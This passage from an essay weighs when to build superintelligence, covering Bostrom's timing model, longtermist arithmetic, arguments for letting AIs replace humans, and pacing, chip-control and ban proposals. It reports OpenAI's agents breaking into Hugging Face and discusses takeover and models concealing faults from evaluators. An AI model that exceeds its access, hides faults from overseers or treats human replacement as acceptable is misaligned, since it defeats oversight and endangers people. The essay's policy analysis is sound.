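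A third reader thought that most people care mainly about those now living. He cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that if everyone alive became infertile but was otherwise happy, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe, even though nobody's life need be shortened. Both can be right, since a concern for future generations that is too weak to change how people spend their money may still be worth a tenth of 1,400 years.

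Habryka also called the purely person-affecting view "deeply sociopathic" as a basis for public decisions. He argued that, by that view, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments do far more for present citizens than for people who might live in the distant future, so the person-affecting view is closer to ordinary politics than the opposite view is. He may be right about how governments behave, but Habryka's objection was about how they should make decisions.

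Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says his probability of doom can also stand for the share of people who die. A 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet anyone who cares at all about humanity's future should think the gamble is worse, because it will probably leave no survivors.

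Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, although his paper lists the 97% figure in a table headed "Acceptable AI-risk". He added that killing people deliberately differs from letting technology advance, and that the second plan creates terrible inequality between those who live and those who die. These are good reasons to reject the lottery, but they depend on rights and fairness, which the calculation leaves out. If rights and fairness count, they may also weigh against the launch.

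### Consent

Operating on a patient against his will wrongs him, even if the odds were good and the operation succeeds. Kulveit objected that in Bostrom's surgery analogy, a planner chooses the date without regard to the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds, so the analysis could inform people no matter who ought to choose. He also expects that the real decision won't be made in the most legitimate way, and he thinks the practical question is how to influence it.

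That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't show that a company may act on the result. The 85-year-old and the 30-year-old want different things, yet the same decision about AI applies to both. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, far more Americans favoured slowing AI development than opposed slowing it, so the public seems reluctant to take the risk. If some people never agree to it, a high average life expectancy doesn't replace their consent.

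The people who decide when to deploy AGI may also have unusual reasons to hurry. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised to find that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but warned that it would be rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept more risk. He concluded that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. For example, a technique that cut the danger from 60% to 40% might persuade an ageing billionaire to deploy AGI when he would otherwise have waited.

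At 58, Häggström has fewer years left than Bostrom's average person, which gives him a personal reason to be more willing to gamble on faster AI development. In *Full speed ahead*, he nevertheless calls the case for acceleration that he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom assigns a positive quality to life after a successful launch and treats death as the worst outcome. A reader, cousin_it, thinks this leaves out the most worrying possibility. If a few powerful people aligned superintelligence with their own wishes, everyone else might live in servitude with no hope of escape. Another reader replied that the rich would have no economic use for servants once machines did everything better. Cousin_it answered that powerful people have often wanted to feel superior, whether or not it was profitable.

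A technology that could keep people healthy for 1,400 years could also keep them in misery for that long. Some readers suggested that Bostrom had excluded such outcomes as too exotic, along with aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation, but tyranny and torture are not exotic.

Adding such an outcome to the calculation can reverse the result. Suppose the launch has a 70% chance of going well, a 20% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of leaving everyone miserable for 1,400 years. If a miserable year is as bad as a good year is good, the launch is worth 0.6 × 1,400 = 840 good years, far more than 40. If a miserable year is ten times as bad, the launch is worth 980 − 1,400 = −420, and people should refuse it. Nobody knows the right weight or probability. But this outcome matters more as superintelligence makes longer lives possible, so once it is included, longer lives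 don't automatically make the launch a better gamble.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that Bostrom had treated progress against ageing without superintelligence as a side issue. If such progress is near, the case for accepting the risks of superintelligence is weaker, just as a heart patient would be foolish to have a dangerous operation if a safe pill was about to reach the market. The paper models what would happen if death rates fell before superintelligence was launched, but doesn't estimate how likely that is.

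Slower aging would make a large difference to how long it is worth waiting. In his example, the rate of age-related decline falls by 90% within five years, after which about as many people would die during a 50-year wait for superintelligence as die now in less than ten years. His basic formula gives a similar answer. If the yearly risk of death fell from 2.5% to 0.25% today, and the danger of a launch started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the best wait would grow from nine years to about 32, and the risk at launch would drop from 19% to under 2%.

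Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, as would cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them. He thinks there is some chance that present methods already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone signs up. He notes that research on ageing has been slow, and hopes that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He sees this as another reason to put any pause as late as possible, when the most capable tools for medical research would be available.

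Rentosertib's slow trials are a reason to doubt both routes. A person who thinks such obstacles will hold back narrower AI for decades should ask why superintelligence would overcome them so much sooner. If she thinks a far more intelligent system would find ways around them, she has a reason to want one. But if she doubts it would, the 1,400 years fall towards 60, and she should accept less risk.

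## How the balance changes when future generations count

The impersonal view, which Bostrom's 2026 timing model sets aside, counts people who haven't been born yet, and they could vastly outnumber people alive today. Over a future of millions of years, launching superintelligence a few decades earlier or later hardly changes the total value, nearly all of which depends on whether the launch goes well.

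### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. If each life lasts about a century, or three billion seconds, every second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. That is his cautious estimate. If computers could run human minds, he puts the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

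This looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Delay removes some years from the start of a very long future, while extinction removes all of them. Suppose that the settled future would last a billion years and that each year is equally valuable. A delay of *t* years then loses *t*/10⁹ of the total, and cutting existential risk by one percentage point gains 1% of it. The two are equal when

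*t* = 0.01 × 10⁹ = 10 million years.

Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers now mostly use the phrase for the loss from failing to achieve a good future, although Bostrom's subtitle refers to the loss from reaching it late.

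The same reasoning transforms the question of when to launch superintelligence. In the simple version of the 2026 model, people should wait until the remaining risk falls to *m*/(*m* + *s*), where *s* is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk and *m* is the rate at which waiting destroys the benefit. For people alive now, *m* was their yearly risk of death, 2.5%. For a billion-year future it is one in a billion. If *s* is still 10%, the threshold falls from 20% to

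10⁻⁹ / (10⁻⁹ + 0.1) ≈ 10⁻⁸,

or one in 100 million. When the risk starts at 50%, reaching that threshold takes about 177 years instead of nine. A starting risk of 5%, which gave the living no reason to wait at all, now justifies waiting about 154 years. The impersonal view therefore doesn't recommend waiting for ever, but practically nobody alive today would see the launch.

Bostrom had already considered the interests of people alive today in the older paper, though Häggström finds his focus on them in 2026 very uncharacteristic. Bostrom wrote that, for someone who cares only about existing people, extinction would be a disaster comparable with world poverty or disease, because it would cut about 40 years from each life. But some of those people might live to enjoy the settled universe, and he argued that technological forecasts have too poor a record for anyone to put the chance of that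 below about 1%, so someone who cares only about existing people should care about speed as well as safety.

### What the argument assumes

Bostrom's argument holds only if future lives are worth living, more such lives are better than fewer, and a year of happiness counts about as much in the distant future as it does now. He thinks some discounting would leave the conclusion intact, but an ordinary rate would not. If humanity has a 90% chance of survival, then at a discount rate of 3% a year, raising that chance to 91% justifies a delay of only a little over four months. Utilitarians usually refuse to discount wellbeing merely because it comes later, and they seem right, since a toothache in 2300 will hurt as much as one today.

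Doubts about space travel weaken the argument less than one might expect. Settling fewer stars would shrink the losses from delay and extinction in the same proportion, so the comparison depends on how long the future lasts, not on how many people it holds. If people never left Earth but lived here for another 500 million years, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of five million years. If humanity would die out in 10,000 years whatever anyone did, the same cut would be worth a delay of a century.

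A deeper objection is that creating happy people benefits nobody, because people who never exist don't miss anything. Some philosophers therefore hold person-affecting views, which value improving people's lives but not creating happy people. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, uses a case of Derek Parfit's to illustrate a problem with this position. If the present generation conserves the environment, it and a later generation each have a wellbeing of 100. If it exploits the environment, it has 110 and the later generation has 50. The choice also affects who meets whom and has children, so the later generation consists of different people in each case. Those who get 50 would otherwise never have lived, so exploitation makes none of them worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, exploitation is therefore not the worse choice, which most people find hard to believe.

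Parfit's case shows that it matters how well future people live, whoever they turn out to be, but not that there ought to be more of them. Someone could want every future generation to be well off and still see no loss in an empty galaxy. She would have much less reason than Bostrom to wait 177 years, though she might still hate the idea of humanity ending.

Very large numbers also let tiny probabilities dominate a decision. Suppose a fundraiser says her project would cut existential risk by one in a trillion. With 10²³ lives at stake, that would save 100 billion people in expectation, far more than a vaccine that is certain to save a million. But nobody can distinguish that probability from one a billion times smaller, at which the project would save only 100 people in expectation and the vaccine would be much better.

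This is a good reason to distrust the woman's appeal, but a weaker reason to ignore the danger from AI. If Carlsmith's estimate of 5% is roughly right, a government that could cut the risk by a percentage point isn't relying on tiny probabilities. A single donor or researcher may be relying on them, because one person's effect on the risk is so small.

The far future is also very hard to predict. Most of what people do now will have effects that fade or that nobody can foresee. Extinction is an exception because its effects don't fade, but it is hard to know which policies make it less likely, or what would follow it. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, says that another species would more likely than not develop civilisation if only *Homo sapiens* died out. It gives about even odds that aliens would settle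 our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. A disease that killed every human might therefore be a smaller loss than Bostrom's figures suggest, but an AI that killed everyone and spread through space would leave much less room for successors.

### Not yet, or never

Another reason for patience, besides the astronomical numbers, is that people can end a delay that turns out to be unnecessary but can't reverse extinction. By Bostrom's figures, a needless ten-year pause would waste one part in 100 million of the future, and researchers might learn something in the meantime.

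Delay isn't perfectly reversible, however. People die in the meantime, and a later launch won't bring them back. A pause can also become hard to end, since an international body with the power to stop AI everywhere might be reluctant to give that power up.

A civilisation without advanced AI also stays exposed to other dangers, such as engineered diseases, nuclear war and, over long enough periods, asteroids. It might never master the biology or engineering needed to remove them. If people lived with roughly present technology until something killed them, they would escape an AI takeover, but such permanent stagnation would itself count as an existential catastrophe.

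This argument assumes that people need advanced AI to get much further. They might get there a thousand years later with narrower tools, a negligible delay on the impersonal view, but they would face other existential dangers in the meantime. Suppose those dangers carry a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would remove them. Waiting then reduces the expected benefit by 0.1% a year instead of one part in a billion. The launch risk worth accepting rises to about 1%, and if that risk starts at 50%, the best wait drops from 177 years to 39. If the other dangers come to 1% a year, the best wait is about 17 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 9%.

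On the impersonal view, how long people should wait to build superintelligence therefore depends almost entirely on how dangerous the world is without it. The starlight wasted during the delay hardly matters. A yearly risk of 0.1% is probably too high an estimate for catastrophes from which humanity would never recover, since it implies nearly a 10% chance each century. The calculation also assumes that AI would remove the other dangers, but AI developed on the way to superintelligence may help somebody design a catastrophic disease.

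Even so, never building superintelligence looks bad over a long enough period. If the risk of extinction stays at 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand. If nothing else could lower that risk, people who care about the distant future should want superintelligence eventually, though they can consistently oppose building it this decade.

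### Survival times flourishing

People could avoid every catastrophe and still make poor use of the future. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that those who care about the long term have neglected this possibility. The essay opens a series from Forethought, which represents the value of the future as

*V* ≈ *S* × *F*.

*S*, for "surviving", is the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. *F*, for "flourishing", is how good the future would be on average if we survive, as a share of the best future people could realistically achieve. MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, which are close to his own views. The table shows what different improvements would be worth.

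| | *S* | *F* | *S* × *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| One point more survival | 81% | 10% | 8.1% |
| One point more flourishing | 80% | 11% | 8.8% |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Best future, same risk | 80% | 100% | 80% |

If the chance of survival is 80% and flourishing (*F*) is 10%, their product is 8%. Adding a point to flourishing then raises the total eight times as much as adding a point to survival. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 2 points to the total, while achieving the best future whenever humanity survives would add 72, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

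The 10% is a judgement about a future nobody can picture. MacAskill suspects that what most people would call utopia, a society like ours but with abundance and without the worst faults, may be far closer in value to the present than to the best possible future. Others may think that a free, healthy and prosperous humanity would have achieved half of what matters. On that view *F* is 50%, and a point of flourishing is worth only 1.6 times a point of survival.

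Forethought adds that a world in need of rescue is probably badly run in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with an *F* of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an *F* of 1% and a 38% risk. On average, *F* is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before. If someone prevents a catastrophe, the odds are 38 to 2 that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth 1.9% on average, not 10%. But the correlation could also help, because whatever makes institutions better at handling AI safely might make them better at everything else, and then a single reform would raise both factors.

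Improving *F* may be much harder than improving *S*, so none of this shows that work on flourishing does more good. If a year's work on *S* can raise it by one point, a year's work on *F* has to raise it by an eighth of a point to match that. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his position and claims only that the two kinds of work are about equally important. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* says that the case "stands or falls" with the actions people can take. Suggestions so far include preventing a small group from using AI to seize power, giving AI good values as well as obedience, and deciding who may claim resources in space. Rules for space need many governments to agree, whereas a company can do alignment research by itself.

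The table also assumes, as Forethought does, that *F* is positive. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader expects our descendants to differ so much from us that the future is worth about nothing on average. If so, ensuring survival gains nothing. It does harm if *F* is negative, meaning that the future holds more misery than happiness. Moorhouse, who wrote part of the series, replied that it leaves out terrible futures to keep the argument focused, not because they are unlikely or unimportant. That is a fair way to divide up the subject, but the table is only as reliable as the assumption that *F* is positive.

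The multiplication gives optimists about AI considerable support, because nearly all of the possible gain lies in making the future better than it would otherwise be. Curing diseases and ending poverty would be only a beginning. But developing AI faster doesn't by itself raise either factor. If a ten-year pause raised *S* from 80% to 85% and *F* from 10% to 11%, the total would rise from 8% to 9.35%, about a sixth, while the delay would lose one part in 100 million. Haste could lower *F* even if everybody survived, for example if the first company to build superintelligence locked in its own values.

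MacAskill proposes aiming for "viatopia" rather than choosing the ideal future now. In viatopia, the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can thrive, and people make large decisions slowly enough to change their minds. Gradual disempowerment would prevent this, even though everyone would still be alive.

### Would happy machines be enough?

On the impersonal view, welfare counts wherever it occurs, even if it isn't human. In *Suicidal Compassion*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026) warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it.

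Some prominent people have expressed such views. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, quotes Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, who compares AI to a child whom no parent would want to be able to switch off. Sutton says that if people were keeping the universe from being as good as it could be, replacing them would be acceptable. Larry Page, a founder of Google, reportedly called digital life the next step in cosmic evolution at a party in 2015. But Sutton doesn't run an AI company, and Page no longer runs Google. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, says few people hold such views but those who do have great influence. This is one insider's impression, and it doesn't establish how much these ideas affect what AI companies do.

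Ordinary moral theories provide surprisingly few reasons against replacing humans with AIs. Hong imagines that the resources for one happy human could support ten AIs, each with a hundred times her wellbeing. Replacing her would multiply total wellbeing by 1,000 and average wellbeing by 100. Giving priority to the worse off doesn't change the verdict. If each individual counts for the square root of their wellbeing, the human contributes 1 and the ten AIs contribute 10 × √100 = 100. By all these measures, the world would improve with each replacement until no humans were left. Only strict person-affecting views avoid this conclusion, because no particular person gains from each swap. But on those views, a world with humans in it isn't better either, because the two worlds can't be compared.

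People who accept replacement can argue that every generation dies and gives way to another, and that if our successors think, love and enjoy their lives, it seems arbitrary to mind that they aren't made of cells. People who hold this view can add that moral progress has often meant extending concern to those previously excluded. A commenter in *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s* on the Effective Altruism Forum complains that Hendrycks rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes its conclusions, and notes that slave owners would have disliked them too.

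Hendrycks's alternative, which he calls Eigenism, weights each being's wellbeing by how closely it is connected to one's own. This protects humanity but has odd results. Another commenter calculates that it gives the family dog about three quarters of the moral weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* objects that, under Eigenism, making quadrillions more copies of a suffering man is hardly bad at all if enough copies already exist.

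So impartiality is difficult to give up, but it doesn't justify gambling on a takeover. A takeover might kill eight billion people, which makes it unlike one generation succeeding another. Nobody knows whether AI systems can feel anything. And a misaligned superintelligence would fill the universe with happy minds only if that was one of its goals or an accidental result of pursuing them.

By Bostrom's arithmetic, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. If a utilitarian thinks that civilisation after an AI takeover would have a 50% chance of being as valuable as ours and a 50% chance of being worthless, reducing takeover risk by one point is worth a delay of five million years. She would reject a ten-year delay for that reduction only if she put the chance of a worthless successor below one in a million, and no credible theory of consciousness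 supports that much confidence.

Hong's assumptions are more dangerous because they imply that a successor could be worth a thousand times as much as we are. If the chance of that is 50%, a takeover looks better on average than a future with only humans. But a utilitarian who reasons this way should compare the takeover with a third possibility, in which people survive, find out which machines can be happy, and then create them on purpose. She could object that people would never agree to do this. She would then have a reason to prefer that humanity lose control, and this is the case in which Hendrycks's fear is best founded.

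Hong's own answer is that the welfare of groups matters as well as that of individuals, and that each addition to a group's welfare counts for less the better off the group already is. As a rough illustration, if each group counts for the square root of its total wellbeing, and AIs turn resources into wellbeing 1,000 times as efficiently as people, the best division gives people about 0.1% of the resources. In the Virgo Supercluster, that share is ten billion stars, enough for 10²⁰ people on Bostrom's cautious figures. Even a utilitarian who simply adds up wellbeing would lose only a thousandth of the total by agreeing to this, so she has little reason to insist on human extinction. People would still need a way to make sure the AIs kept to the agreement.

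## How fast to proceed: acceleration, pacing or a ban

In Bostrom's timing model, the best choice for people alive today is to launch superintelligence immediately or wait up to about 16 years, depending on how dangerous it is and how quickly safety work reduces the danger. Anyone who also considers future generations may want to wait more than a century. People were proposing a similar range of policies in late 2026. Some wanted companies to build AI as fast as they could, some wanted them to slow down a little, and others wanted governments to prohibit superintelligence.

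### The price of a year's delay

Marc Andreessen made the best-known case for speed in two 2023 essays. In "Why AI Will Save the World" (June), he predicted that every child would have a patient AI tutor and every scientist a tireless AI collaborator. He dismissed the fear of extinction, arguing that AI is mathematics and code and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He worried most that China would come to dominate AI. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (October), he argued that slowing AI leads to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder".

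About 62 million people die each year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose that AI would eventually prevent all of these deaths, and that a one-year slowdown would postpone this by a year. The slowdown would then lead to 62 million more deaths. Human extinction would kill 8 billion people, so the slowdown would still save lives on average if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points. A two-year slowdown would have to reduce the risk by about 1.6 points.

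Even someone who cares only about people alive today should want the slowdown if she puts the risk at 10% and expects two more years of safety work to halve it. If she puts the risk at 1%, she should not want it, because removing the risk completely would do less good than the slowdown does harm. Andreessen and his opponents value the same lives, so his conclusion depends mostly on his belief that the danger is tiny.

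If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the slowdown would cause half as many extra deaths as it would if AI prevented them all. Slow clinical trials don't reduce that number, because a cure that takes ten years to test still arrives a year late if the research starts a year late. But a shortage of patients for trials might delay the cure anyway, and then the slowdown in AI would cause fewer extra deaths.

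President Trump supported Andreessen's position in September 2026, when he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He may not have meant what researchers mean by the word, since he had just ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

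Some entrepreneurs object more to the regulators than to the slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who complains that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that only rich companies can afford to comply with complicated rules. Both dangers are real and are good reasons to limit a regulator's powers and let courts review its decisions, but they don't make AI any safer.

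Not everyone who wants rapid progress opposes a slowdown. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that "smooth AI is fast AI". The history of nuclear power gives this some support, because the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl helped stop new construction in several countries for decades.

### Defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as its speed. In "My techno-optimism" (2023), he proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means first speeding up technologies that make people easier to protect than to attack. For example, he favours better indoor air filtering, which would slow both natural and engineered epidemics and be hard to use as a weapon. He would hold back superintelligent AI that acts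 on its own.

Many technologies are harder to classify than an air filter. GPT-6 Cyber is good at finding flaws in the Firefox browser, and whether that helps or does harm depends on whether Firefox's programmers or criminals learn of the flaws first. A company can give such a model to defenders first, but that helps only until attackers get something equally good.

Defensive technologies such as air filters and secure browsers wouldn't stop a superintelligence that could outwit the people using them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who prefer resilience to restrictions, don't expect to face such a system soon. Buterin takes the possibility more seriously. In "d/acc: one year later" (2025), he suggested making people legally liable for harm done with AI. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Under his proposal,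 every large AI chip would stop working unless several international bodies signed a permission each week. The same signatures would cover all the chips, so nobody could quietly exempt a friendly country.

Defensive acceleration makes most sense to someone who mainly fears misuse and thinks defenders can stay ahead if they start early. It is the easiest of the proposals to agree on, because air filters are worth having whatever anyone believes about superintelligence, but that agreement would end once someone had to decide whether to switch off the chips.

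### From a letter to a plan

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow it down. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, the first 1,134 signatories included Amodei and two of his co-founders at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that a day later there were 1,224 signatories, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter.

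AI companies that want to slow down may still not do it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares them to the two prisoners in that dilemma, who would both do better by staying silent but each gain by betraying the other. Two AI companies may both prefer a slow race to a fast one, but each can win by speeding up if the other slows down, and has to speed up if the other does. An agreement solves this only if each company can tell whether its rivals are keeping it.

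Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, begins with that problem. He wrote the essay in September, after two developments had changed his mind. AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives independent evaluators permanent access much like that of its own employees, so that they can check whether it does what it claims.
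2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, since some agreements between competitors may be illegal.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, especially China, and find ways to verify them.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praises both commitments but says that the evaluators haven't received everything an employee would see, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. That reason is understandable, but the limited access is a serious weakness, because an evaluator who sees only what a company chooses to show can't reassure the company's rivals.

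### What would people do with the time?

In 2023, more than a thousand researchers and business leaders called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, but no company paused. Amodei thinks the proposal made little sense then, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of information about alignment. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

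This partly answers the objection that a pause would be wasted. Researchers now have real failures to study and automated researchers to help them. But in Bostrom's model, when the risk starts at 50%, a delay of a year or two is long enough only if research removes most of the remaining risk each year. Amodei must believe that the risk is already fairly low, that research will be fast, or that a longer delay can't be achieved.

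His reasoning resembles Bostrom's advice to put any pause near the end. Both depend on people recognising the right moment. If a model learns to hide its faults, studying it may reveal less just when the findings matter most.

### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, at the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess the risks of models they train or use internally, submit to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, and would let the authorities block training or deployment when capability outpaced safeguards.

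The fourth principle, the most novel, would bar a new model that advanced the frontier from helping to build its successor for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares this to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would have little effect while each generation takes many months to build. But if AI cut that time to a week, the wait would limit a company to at most about six generations a year at 60 days, or four at 90 days.

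The two-month wait limits how often AI can improve itself but not how large each improvement is, so a company could put more changes into every generation. Two months may also be too short to find a fault that the model is concealing, though it allows much more time to look than no wait would.

Anthropic is introducing its own wait, but it lasts only 14 days and exempts safety research. That would permit about 26 generations a year, so it would hardly restrain a model that could improve itself quickly. The prisoner's dilemma predicts the difference between 14 days and 90. Amodei is prepared to accept a strict limit if his rivals have to accept it too.

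Any limit on AI progress also requires a way to measure that progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to use perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word of a text. A perplexity of ten means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Perplexity falls as models improve, so companies could agree to limit how fast it falls. OpenAI has published its own figures and asked other companies to do the same.

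Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that changes fairly smoothly. But it describes a model after pretraining, and a company could make that model far more capable in later stages or by running thousands of copies together. The company might therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still build something much more dangerous than its rivals did.

### The companies' own pauses

Amodei says Anthropic delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve the new model's alignment and protect it from theft. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January, and has suspended general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. OpenAI had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

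Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the year or two he hopes for. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. A pause by one company shows that the company can withstand a pause, but may do little to slow the field.

Governments have also imposed delays, sometimes without calling them safety measures. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in the summer to comply with American export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials examined what it could do. The administration that imposed these restrictions also refuses to slow AI down, and Fortune says it applied few rules and explained little. If pacing were set by law, companies could at least know in advance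 what they have to do.

Congress hasn't taken up Amodei's five principles. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, says they met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. People who want more than pacing were also critical. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei never explains why he thinks powerful AI can be made safe, or how Anthropic would find out that it was wrong. He also suspects that companies could satisfy a law on risk assessments by writing one report for the government and relying on a different one internally.

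### Would China overtake America?

The most common objection to any slowdown in the United States is that China would keep developing AI. Trump said in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Amodei himself thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He wants to slow progress at home while denying China advanced chips, the machines that make them and remote access to data centres.

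China's government objected to the second half of this plan. A foreign ministry spokesman said fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026). Amodei's third step needs China's cooperation, and his export controls make that harder to get. But China might have less reason to negotiate if it expected to catch up anyway. The US and Chinese governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

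How much of its lead the United States would lose by slowing down depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American companies. They learn from American models' answers and from American companies' published ideas and proven methods.

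If American companies went at half speed for a year, they would do six months' less work than planned. Their lead would almost disappear if China kept up its present pace, but Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer new models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

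Cutting computing power slows progress less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If companies normally quadruple their computing power every year, one that gives up half of it falls only six months behind. Delaying the public release of finished models would give testers more time but might not slow progress at all, because companies could still use the unreleased models to build better ones.

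These estimates weaken the racing objection but don't remove it. A lead of six or seven months is shorter than the one or two years Amodei wants, and nobody has observed how China behaves when it has no frontrunner to follow. The risk of a modest unilateral American slowdown looks acceptable, but a long slowdown would be much safer with an agreement.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares think that no practical slowdown would be enough. They want a treaty that stops everyone from building superintelligence, starting with controls on the chips, which a few factories make and which run in large buildings that use a lot of power. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that nobody be allowed to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 unless international inspectors monitor their use. If a country refused to stop and diplomacy failed, they think other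 countries should be prepared to destroy its data centre.

A broader group supports a conditional ban. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatures soon afterwards.

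Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, introduced a stricter bill in September 2026. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, and that the bill has support from several employees of AI companies but little chance of passing. Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have also proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres. Compliance would be easier to check than with a ban on superintelligence, but the moratorium would affect hospitals' software as well as dangerous research.

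Making a ban on superintelligence permanent is harder to defend than the ban itself. On the impersonal view, people should be willing to wait a very long time for superintelligence, but a world that never builds it stays exposed to other catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute's conditions allow for it to be built eventually. Any law can be repealed, so "permanently" may mean less than it appears to.

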